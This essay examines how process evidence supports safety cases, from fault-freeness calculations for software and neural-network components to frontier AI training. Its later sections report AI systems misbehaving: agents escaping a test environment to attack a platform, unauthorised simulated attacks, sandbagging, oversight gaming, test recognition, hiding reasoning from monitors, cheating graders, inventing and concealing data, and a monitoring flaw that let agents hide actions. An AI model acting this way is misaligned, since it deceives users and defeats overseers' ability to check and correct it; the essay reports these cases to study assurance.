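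Finding a leak doesn't prove that it caused the high score, but researchers can test this by reintroducing the leak. In *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, a team tried to reproduce the results of five publications on judging the quality of images and video. The methods performed far below the published figures. When the team deliberately introduced the suspected leaks, it reproduced the published figures for four of the five.

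All of this work concerns scientific papers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that engineers can also detect leakage by trying the model on a small scale in real use, and that a rough idea of performance is often good enough for a product. Neither point helps much with a safety-critical component, because the trial could hurt people and the safety requirement may set an exact limit. Prediction competitions are a better precedent, since an impartial third party withholds the test data until the end. The separate verification team in AMLAS has much the same role.

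Kapoor and Narayanan also propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. The answers should support three arguments: the test data had no influence on training, every input is legitimate, and the test data represent the cases the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have revealed the leaks in all four civil-war papers, but this is a weak test because they already knew about the leaks. They acknowledge that a researcher can fill in a sheet incorrectly, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

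Evidence that a team avoided leakage therefore has the supporting role that Habli and colleagues gave to process evidence. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leaks, the complex models' scores became more believable but worse.

### Putting process evidence into a calculation

In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) agree with the critics that there is no scientific basis for concluding that a given set of precautions will keep a program's failure rate below a given number. But they think an assessor could use process evidence to estimate the probability that a program has no faults (meaning none that could violate a safety requirement), and combine that estimate with test results. Developers take precautions to avoid faults, and with simple enough software they may avoid them all. A program with no faults will never fail, however long people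 use it.

Let p be this probability before testing. If the program does have faults, suppose that it fails on each demand with probability q. A program without faults always passes n independent demands, while a faulty one passes them with probability x = (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of passing n demands is therefore p + (1 − p)x, and the probability of passing 2n is p + (1 − p)x². Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that a program which has passed n demands will pass n more:

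(p + (1 − p)x²) / (p + (1 − p)x)

Nobody knows x, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest result. If x is close to 0, a faulty program would almost certainly have failed already, so passing the test is excellent evidence that there are no faults. If x is 1, the faults never cause a failure. In both cases the result is close to 1. The worst case is in between, where a faulty program has a reasonable chance of passing the first n demands and then failing on one of the next n. The slope of the expression is zero when (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0, which gives x = √p / (1 + √p). Substituting this value back gives the worst-case probability:

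2√p / (1 + √p)

For p = 0.9 this is 97.4 per cent, and for p = 0.5 it is 82.8 per cent, consistent with the paper's "more than 95%" and "above 80%". For p = 0 the result is 0, because a pessimist can always imagine a program that was very lucky to pass the test and will fail soon afterwards.

A faulty program might have any of a range of failure rates, but allowing for this does not make the result worse. For a given average of x, the average of x² is lowest when x has only one possible value.

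The same method works for longer and shorter periods. This table gives the worst-case probability of no failures after a program has passed n demands:

| Prior probability of no faults | Next n/10 demands | Next n | Next 10n | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 48.1% | 15.7% | 10% |

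The last column shows the method's main advantage. Testing alone supports predictions only about periods comparable to the test, but confidence that the program has no faults sets a minimum on its chance of running without failure for its whole life. Testing can make up for a weak process argument over short periods, but predictions over long periods depend almost entirely on p.

Assessors who don't want to assume the worst sometimes treat all failure rates as equally likely for a faulty program. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this assumption is optimistic, although it sounds cautious because it means that a faulty program fails on half of all demands on average. A program that bad would almost certainly fail early in the test, so passing even a few demands seems to prove that there are no faults. If the prior probability of no faults is 0.5 and the program passes 1,000 demands, the assumption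 gives a 99.95 per cent chance of passing 1,000 more, compared with 82.8 per cent in the worst case.

### How certifiers might already be reasoning

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, contend that this calculation explains how aircraft software certification works. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at Level D, 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Rushby and colleagues suggest that meeting more objectives leads to more confidence that the software has no faults serious enough to matter at that level, and not, as is usually assumed, to a lower failure rate.

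Flight tests cover far fewer flights than certifiers care about. A new aircraft might make 1,000 flights before approval, while all aircraft of its type might make 100 million to a billion over their lifetime. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If no failures occur, those months become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

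The account is plausible, but the early margins are small. Rushby and colleagues say that when p is above 0.9, the prediction is "well above" p as long as past flights make up at least a tenth of the total. With p = 0.9 and past flights at a tenth of the total, the worst-case prediction is about 93 per cent, only three points above p. The first passengers also fly when there is least evidence, and later predictions depend on the evidence from their flights.

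The argument therefore depends on where p comes from. Strigini and Povyakalo describe two possible sources: a series of similar products that the same organisation made in the same way and that turned out to have no faults, and knowledge of how many faults verification usually catches. For example, suppose that programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before verification, and that verification finds each fault with a probability of 95 per cent. An average of 0.1 faults would remain. If faults occur independently, the probability of having none is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90 per cent.

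Both sources require records of earlier projects, but even good records can show only that nobody found a fault in an old product, not that it had none. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure rate very close to zero, which barely changes the predictions as long as the rate is low enough for the period in question.

Without records, an assessor has to rely on expert opinion. According to the paper, people estimate probabilities well when they make frequent predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn the true failure rate of any of them. Two honest experts could easily choose 0.9 and 0.5 for the same program, and the table shows how much this difference matters.

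### Components that nobody expects to be perfect

A single failure reduces the probability of "no faults" to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches what people do when supposedly faultless software fails. People take the software out of service, fix it and build a new argument, or show that the fault is tolerable.

The same rule makes no sense for a road-sign recogniser, whose developers need a claim that allows for some errors. A recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 2,000 meets a limit of one in 1,000, but it will probably make a mistake within the first few thousand tests. Its developers know in advance that it isn't perfect, so p is close to zero before testing begins and the worst-case calculation provides almost no assurance.

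In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) adapt the method by replacing the probability that there are no faults with a confidence θ that the error rate is no higher than some bound ε. The assessor uses the process evidence to justify this confidence. The error rate is the proportion of inputs that the network gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it will occur in use.

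Zhao and colleagues connect this rate to the development process by dividing it into three parts. Suppose a recogniser misreads ten signs in 10,000. Two might be so muddy that no classifier could read them from the picture (the Bayes error). Another three might be signs that even the best possible network of this design would misread (the approximation error). The trained network misreads the last five, although the best network of this design would read them correctly (the estimation error). Work on the problem and the data affects the first part, the choice of network affects the second, and training affects the third.

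They suggest that developers should aim to reduce the second and third parts to zero, and that an assessor might have some confidence that the developers have succeeded. The results of D'Amour and colleagues make such success hard to believe for a typical network. If 50 networks of the same design get different scores on the same pixelated images, at most a few can be the best possible for those images, and the rest must have some estimation error.

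The weaker claim, with a bound above zero, is more useful. Suppose the requirement is an error rate of at most r, and the recogniser has passed n tests without an error. The pessimistic assessor assumes that if the process claim is true, the error rate is exactly ε, the highest rate it allows. If the claim is false, the assessor assumes a rate just above r, since an unacceptable recogniser has the best chance of passing if it is only slightly unacceptable. The worst-case confidence that the recogniser meets its requirement is then:

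θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ)

With this expression we can work out how much testing a good process saves. Let r be one in 1,000 and ε be one in 10,000. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the team needs the following number of tests without an error:

| Prior confidence from the process (θ) | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 1% | 8,373 |

The ordinary calculation, which ignores process, requires about 3,000 tests. A very convincing process argument reduces the number of photographs needed by around 2,200, and an unconvincing one increases it by a few thousand. At these values of r and ε, collecting the photographs may well be easier than settling an argument about θ. But if both r and ε are 1,000 times lower, the numbers in the table are about 1,000 times higher, and a good process removes the need for more than two million tests. Process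 evidence is therefore most useful when the requirement is strict, but that is also when θ is hardest to justify.

A single error during testing can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. The claim that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 allows for a perfect recogniser, so a pessimist could put all the favourable belief on perfection, which one error rules out. The assessor can prevent this by also setting a minimum error rate, which is reasonable when nobody thinks the component is perfect. With a minimum of one in 20,000 and θ = 50 per cent, a recogniser that makes one error in 6,000 tests still gets a worst-case confidence of about 94 per cent.

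Unlike the original method, this one gives no minimum chance of error-free operation that holds for the life of the car. A recogniser that misreads one sign in 10,000 has less than a 3 per cent chance of reading ten signs a day for ten years without a mistake.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues show with a simple example how formal verification might supply θ and ε. Imagine that all the possible inputs lie along a line. Around each of a set of known inputs, a tool proves that the network's answer doesn't change within a certain distance. If these stretches cover 99.9 per cent of the line and every input is equally likely, the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. The assessor then sets θ below 100 per cent to allow for doubts, such as a fault in the tool or a nearby input that should have had a different answer. (The network also has to be right about the known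 inputs.)

The example is much harder to apply to photographs. In an image with 1,000 pixels, a region that spans 90 per cent of each pixel's range contains only 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. This fraction exaggerates the difficulty, since most possible images are noise. But to get a more realistic figure, the team has to know how likely each real image is, which is the problem of the operational profile again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to set θ, and that linking other development activities to the error rate is an open challenge.

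Retraining might offer another source of evidence. If θ is the confidence that a process produces an acceptable recogniser, a team could run the process 50 times with different seeds and count how many recognisers are acceptable. This would take computing time but need no new photographs. But all 50 would share the same data. If none of the photographs shows a stop sign with the sun behind it, all 50 could pass the test and still fail to recognise such a sign on the road.

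Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a related method for autonomous vehicles, because demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone would take too many miles to be feasible. They expect knowledge gained before road testing to help considerably if the vehicle's design gives strong reasons to expect safety, but a vehicle that depends on one large network for everything gives few such reasons.

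Process evidence may do more for the simple monitor beside a learned component than for the component itself. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss two-channel systems that fail only if both channels fail, and in which one channel may be perfect. If the monitor is perfect, the system is safe whatever the learned component does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that the learned component fails multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If these are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the probability of system failure is at most one in 100,000.

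This partly avoids the earlier problem that a monitor may fail when the component does. Whether the monitor has a fault doesn't change from one sign to the next, so a fault is no more likely to exist when the recogniser meets a difficult sign. The assessor still needs separate grounds for the two probabilities. "Perfect" is also a strict condition. A map of stop signs that leaves out temporary ones is certainly imperfect, so the argument doesn't work for it. It could work for a few lines of code that block an instruction to descend towards another aircraft, provided the same claim covers the monitor's sensors.

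### Data that would settle the question

To establish how well process evidence predicts failures, researchers would need data on what the developers of many systems did and how often each system failed in use. An assessor could then look up how often processes like the one under assessment had produced an acceptable component.

In 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo wrote that nobody had systematically collected failure data for similar software, though they thought some organisations might have enough internal records for their own use. A year later, Rushby and colleagues proposed to begin by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of a related fault. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never had such a failure, but they reported no results for either proposal. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues were still suggesting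 that a repository of neural networks developed in similar ways might help.

If 90 per cent of components from teams with a separate verification group met their targets, compared with 70 per cent from other teams, such a study would usually need only about 60 components of each kind to detect the difference. The cause would be harder to establish, because teams with a separate group may also have more money and better engineers, and because standards require stricter processes for the most dangerous systems, which may be harder to build. Each component would also need enough use for failures to appear, so the study would be practical for a target of one error in 1,000 demands but not for one error in a billion hours.

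Learned components have an advantage here, because researchers can repeat much of their development cheaply. Paying 100 teams to write the same flight-control program would be too expensive, but D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks for one experiment. Researchers could train 100 sign recognisers, randomly assigning half to learn from labels checked by two people instead of one, and compare all 100 on roads that none of the labellers had seen. The comparison would show whether the second check reduces errors and by how much. Researchers would still need records from real projects to find out how often labellers skip that check when a deadline is close.

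## Whether process arguments extend to general-purpose models

Researchers could compare 100 sign recognisers because they agree on what a sign recogniser should do and can therefore count its mistakes. Developers now also train models that have no single function. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that developers create without explicitly considering the final system that will use it. The same model might be used to summarise a contract and to act as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a web browser and a code editor.

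Developers usually train such a model in two main stages. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks, such as fixing a faulty program.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The argument for the sign recogniser began with a specific hazard, a car driving straight through a junction. For a general-purpose model, nobody can say which outputs are hazardous without knowing who will act on them. "Add 100 mL" is harmless in a recipe but could kill a patient if a nurse is setting an infusion pump. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models currently available, have therefore tended to start from a few extreme harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to Habli and colleagues, work on safety cases for these models has focused almost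 exclusively on such large-scale risks and has examined capabilities in isolation from any particular use. This approach gives the argument a starting point but leaves out harms that depend on how an output is used, such as the infusion error.

Requirements are also hard to specify. A requirement such as "The model must not do anything the user hasn't authorised" applies to every task, but what counts as authorised differs each time, and users rarely spell it out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. It did this substantially less often when researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Part of the safety requirement was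 therefore in the user's instructions, which the developer can't review in advance.

The text used for next-token prediction can't supply the missing requirements. Banks and Ashmore could treat labelled photographs as a kind of requirement because each label records the right answer, but this text records what people happened to write, including faulty programs and bad medical advice. A reviewer who looked for contradictions in it, as Banks and Ashmore recommend, would find a great many and couldn't call them defects. The reinforcement-learning tasks are closer to a statement of intent, since the developer chooses each task and decides what earns a reward. Reinforcement learning therefore offers more support for a process argument about a general-purpose model than any other stage.

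General-purpose models also have no operational domain to sample from. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. Astra produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intend) as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Even if the simulation had found none, the 3/n rule would have supported an upper limit on their rate of only about one in 18,000 for tasks of that kind, and no limit for medical questions. OpenAI argues in a post on long-running models that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

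A process argument is easier to make once somebody builds a specific product with a general-purpose model. A hospital that uses the model only to draft discharge letters can list hazards, write requirements and collect letters for testing. But the company that trains the model has to decide whether to continue training before it knows about this use.

### Two ways to extend the safety case

Habli and colleagues, several of whom also developed AMLAS, propose "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) safety cases. These combine an argument about ethical trade-offs, such as between safety and privacy, with an argument about the hazards of the whole system. An argument about the model sits beneath both. For a single-purpose model, the developer follows AMLAS and justifies the training and test data. For a general-purpose model, the developer makes claims about particular capabilities and the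 guardrails on them. The evidence for these claims is mainly evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

In this outline, the development process is much less prominent for general-purpose models. AMLAS has whole stages for data and learning, while the evidence for a general-purpose model mostly concerns the finished model. Habli and colleagues extend older practice with a way to connect a model's capabilities to a system with hazards. For example, they treat a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon as a publicly accessible source of knowledge. Engineers can then ask who would use it and what would limit the harm. This is a sensible way to identify a hazard, but somebody has to think of the capability first.

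Habli and colleagues illustrate the BIG Argument with examples from several fields, including a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These examples can show how the argument's parts connect, but a full safety case with published test results, like SMIRK's, would be a harder test. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory method, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

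Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that conventional engineers specify what a system will do and then build it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training. A safety case that traces behaviour back to a specification therefore can't fully apply, and developers have to revise the case as they learn more. The paper classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that developers can use, and provides reusable templates and patterns for four situations: finding capabilities through evaluation, judging risk when no right answer exists, updating a model, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

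The approach has been applied to a real AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Nobody has a list of correct scores for tenders, so an assessor might argue that the system is no worse than the people who did the job before. Suppose two human panels choose different winners in 10 of 100 competitions, and the system disagrees with a panel in only eight. The system then seems at least as consistent as people are. But if all eight disagreements went against small firms, the system could be unfair in a way that the total doesn't show. The comparison also relies on human panels that nobody certified.

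Lee and colleagues also point out that many organisations depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A government department in that position could suddenly lose its evidence, because its tests would apply to the old version and it would probably know nothing about how the supplier had trained the new one.

The tender system is a real application, which many templates lack. But it has a single function, evaluating tenders, so the assessor has the defined hazards, requirements and operational domain that a general-purpose model lacks. The case study therefore can't show whether the approach would work for a model whose uses haven't been decided.

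### What OpenAI claims about training

OpenAI has proposed arguments about the training of general-purpose models. In July 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

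The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines and notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run, and that those responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

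An outsider would need different evidence for each practice:

| Practice | What it should prevent | What an outsider would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and people check the training tasks | The model earning rewards for cheating | A random sample of tasks, to count the faults that remain |
| Graders don't see the model's reasoning | The model learning to hide its intentions | What every grader received in every run |
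| Developers measure how often the model recognises a test, and block a run above a threshold | Misleadingly good test results | The threshold, how they measured it, and which runs they stopped |
| Write-once storage for records of what agents did | Anyone altering the evidence | Proof that all records go there |
| Models from the training run attack their own sandbox, the sealed environment that contains them | Escape during training | The weaknesses found, and those still open |
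| Several managers can each veto a run | Commercial pressure overriding doubts | Minutes, including any vetoes |

Each practice is specific enough for an auditor to check, unlike a general claim of careful training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Outsiders can assess that evidence only if OpenAI shares it.

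### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can monitor it for signs that a model plans to do something wrong. During reinforcement learning, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and that score sets the reward.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It could fix the fault, or it could cheat by making the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers. Suppose also that an honest repair succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and that the grader can't detect the cheating from the finished program.

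| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees only the result | Average reward if the grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

If the grader sees the reasoning, silent cheating earns the most reward, so training pushes the model towards it. If the grader sees only the result, silent and open cheating earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to hide its plan. A separate monitor can then read the plan, and the developer can fix the task. Hiding the reasoning from the grader preserves evidence of cheating, but doesn't stop the model from learning to cheat. Process evidence had the same supporting role in conventional software.

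The claim that graders never saw the reasoning is a process claim because nobody can check it by testing the finished model. Two models could give the same answers to every question even if one writes honest reasoning and the other has learned to write reasoning that looks harmless. To verify the claim, an outsider would need a list of training runs, a way to confirm that none is missing, and the code that prepares each grader's input. They would also need to check for indirect ways that grading could influence the reasoning. A model may repeat its reasoning in its final answer, which the grader does see, or it may learn from text that an earlier, badly trained model produced. OpenAI's guidelines cover part of this problem. Under them, developers should track every use of a misaligned model's output, including to generate data or score other models.

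OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule by giving graders access to the chains of thought in some of the training for its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use those models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The reviewer at Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the mistake, because customers using the models could not have noticed it.

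Following the rule may not be enough either. OpenAI measures how often a model can change its chain of thought when told to, for example by avoiding a particular word. It wants this figure to be low, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. Two results were encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The accompanying study found that one common kind of reinforcement learning made such control much rarer.

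The later figures are much worse. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent, and Astra 60.9 per cent. These three figures are comparable with each other but not with the March figure, because longer reasoning is harder for models to control. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote none. Not showing graders the reasoning removes one incentive for a model to hide things, but doesn't stop it from becoming able to hide them. A safety case that relied on the March result would have needed rewriting within six months.

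Anthropic, another AI company, supports its safety claims differently. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that evaluations found no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic can make this argument without showing that any training practice works, but the earlier assessment must be right and the tests must be sensitive enough to detect a decline. If each of ten successive models were 10 per cent more likely to misbehave than the one before, tests might miss every increase, yet the last model would be about 2.6 times as likely to misbehave as the original model.

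### When a model recognises the test

Product evidence depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI's tests of Astra found examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, and of "oversight gaming", in which it reasons about how people are assessing it and acts in ways that can undermine the assessment. OpenAI says this doesn't mean Astra routinely deceives users. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a similar worry from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He described a scenario in which models recognise alignment tests, aim for a good score, and behave completely differently in real use.

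We can work out how much this would matter. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and s the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − s)r. Suppose it passes 3,000 independent tests, which would normally support a limit of one in 1,000. The limit on r is now 0.001/(1 − s):

| Share of tests the model recognises | Limit on its misbehaviour in real use |
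|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 800 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| All | No limit |

On these figures, a model that recognised 20 per cent of its tests would hardly be a problem if recognition were spread evenly. But recognition is probably uneven, so the model might recognise nearly all of the tests that matter most. For example, to find out whether a model will steal a password, testers have to leave one within reach, and that may be what makes the test look staged.

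Nobody can observe s directly, either. Researchers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model that controls its reasoning well could recognise a test without writing that it had. OpenAI's blocking threshold would then become easier to pass as models get better at leaving this out of their reasoning.

Training can also fail to distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests. If every training task looks like a test, both models earn the same reward, so the training is underspecified, as it was for the small stop-sign recogniser.

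All this makes process evidence relatively more valuable. A model can behave differently when it is being tested, but it can't change the record of what a grader received last month unless someone has left that record editable. Write-once storage, which stops anyone (including the model) from editing it, therefore matters more here than it would for a sign recogniser.

Testers can also make their tests more realistic. After a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI built evaluations from the observed failures and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is useful product evidence, but it covers only the kinds of failure people had already noticed.

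### Whether good training practice is enough

Supporters of process arguments can argue that training is easier to inspect than behaviour. The record of what graders received is huge but finite, so a program can search all of it, but nobody can list everything people will ask a model to do. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks OpenAI's proposals might not be enough but would be a very large advance if OpenAI fully implemented them.

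A more ambitious process argument relies on the training method to produce safe behaviour. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. In a debate, a second AI system of similar ability points out flaws in the agent's work, so people can judge answers they couldn't check alone. Training by debate is supposed to teach the agent to be honest, and further training during use to keep it honest. The sketch includes guarantees about exploration, presumably because the agent could otherwise avoid situations in which debate would correct it. If every step held, the training method would be a reason to trust behaviour that nobody had tested. The sketch sets out the research still needed to make debate work, so it is better read as a plan than as evidence about any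 current model.

Critics answer that no known training practice reliably produces a stated behaviour. Developers concede much of this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early argument for using safety cases, acknowledged that nobody knew how to reliably assure more dangerous future systems. Anthropic, in safety case sketches from the same period, judged that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

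GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release, illustrates the problem. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission. An experienced developer had produced a model that was worse aligned than its predecessor, and discovered this through testing. (OpenAI published its training guidelines at about the same time, so the case isn't a test of them.) The company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. If that works, the same base model will have led to both an unacceptable model and an acceptable one, and a reader could hardly have predicted which to expect from a general description of the process.

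In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine frontier safety cases from the viewpoint of conventional assurance. Their case study is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They find "significant limitations" in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed, but they want to rebuild safety cases on established practice rather than reject them.

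The critics have the stronger argument about behaviour. Nobody has shown that a list of good training practices makes misbehaviour rarer by any particular amount, so an assessor has no basis for the prior confidence θ that Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires. Supporters have a stronger case when they claim only that keeping graders away from the reasoning and preventing changes to the records make other evidence more believable. OpenAI can defend those practices without claiming that they make a model safe, but its safety argument must then rely more on containment and monitoring.

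### Who checks the developer

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose products depend on it. OpenAI's guidelines give vetoes to its own managers. Decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient may go to its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Internal reviewers understand the system and can stop a run quickly, but their employer loses money when they do.

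OpenAI's record of disclosure is mixed. In September 2026 it published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. However, The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI described the six reports as an initial set that did not indicate how often such misbehaviour occurs, so an assessor could use them to identify hazards but not to estimate a failure rate.

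In a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the pair had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

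The review by two people, who found serious problems in three weeks, is much better evidence than a company's description of its own monitoring. But they reviewed the monitoring system, so their findings don't establish whether graders saw any model's reasoning or whether the training tasks rewarded cheating. Redwood's review of the grading accident came closer to auditing training, although it assessed an analysis that OpenAI had written.

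Official oversight has not filled this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only in some cases to those it uses internally. A model still in training may therefore fall outside it. In October 2026, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge during development itself and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI wants to help developers agree on best practice, which could later inform standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

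*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories and watch production as it happens. Permanent access would help examiners check claims about training, because an examiner who arrives afterwards sees only the records the developer kept.

Besides reading records, such an examiner could test the company's checks. With the agreement of a few senior managers, the examiner could secretly set up small training runs in which the grader does see the reasoning, and see whether the checks caught them. If the checks caught ten out of ten planted faults, the examiner could be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 26 per cent of faults like these. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would require the checks to catch 59 out of 59.
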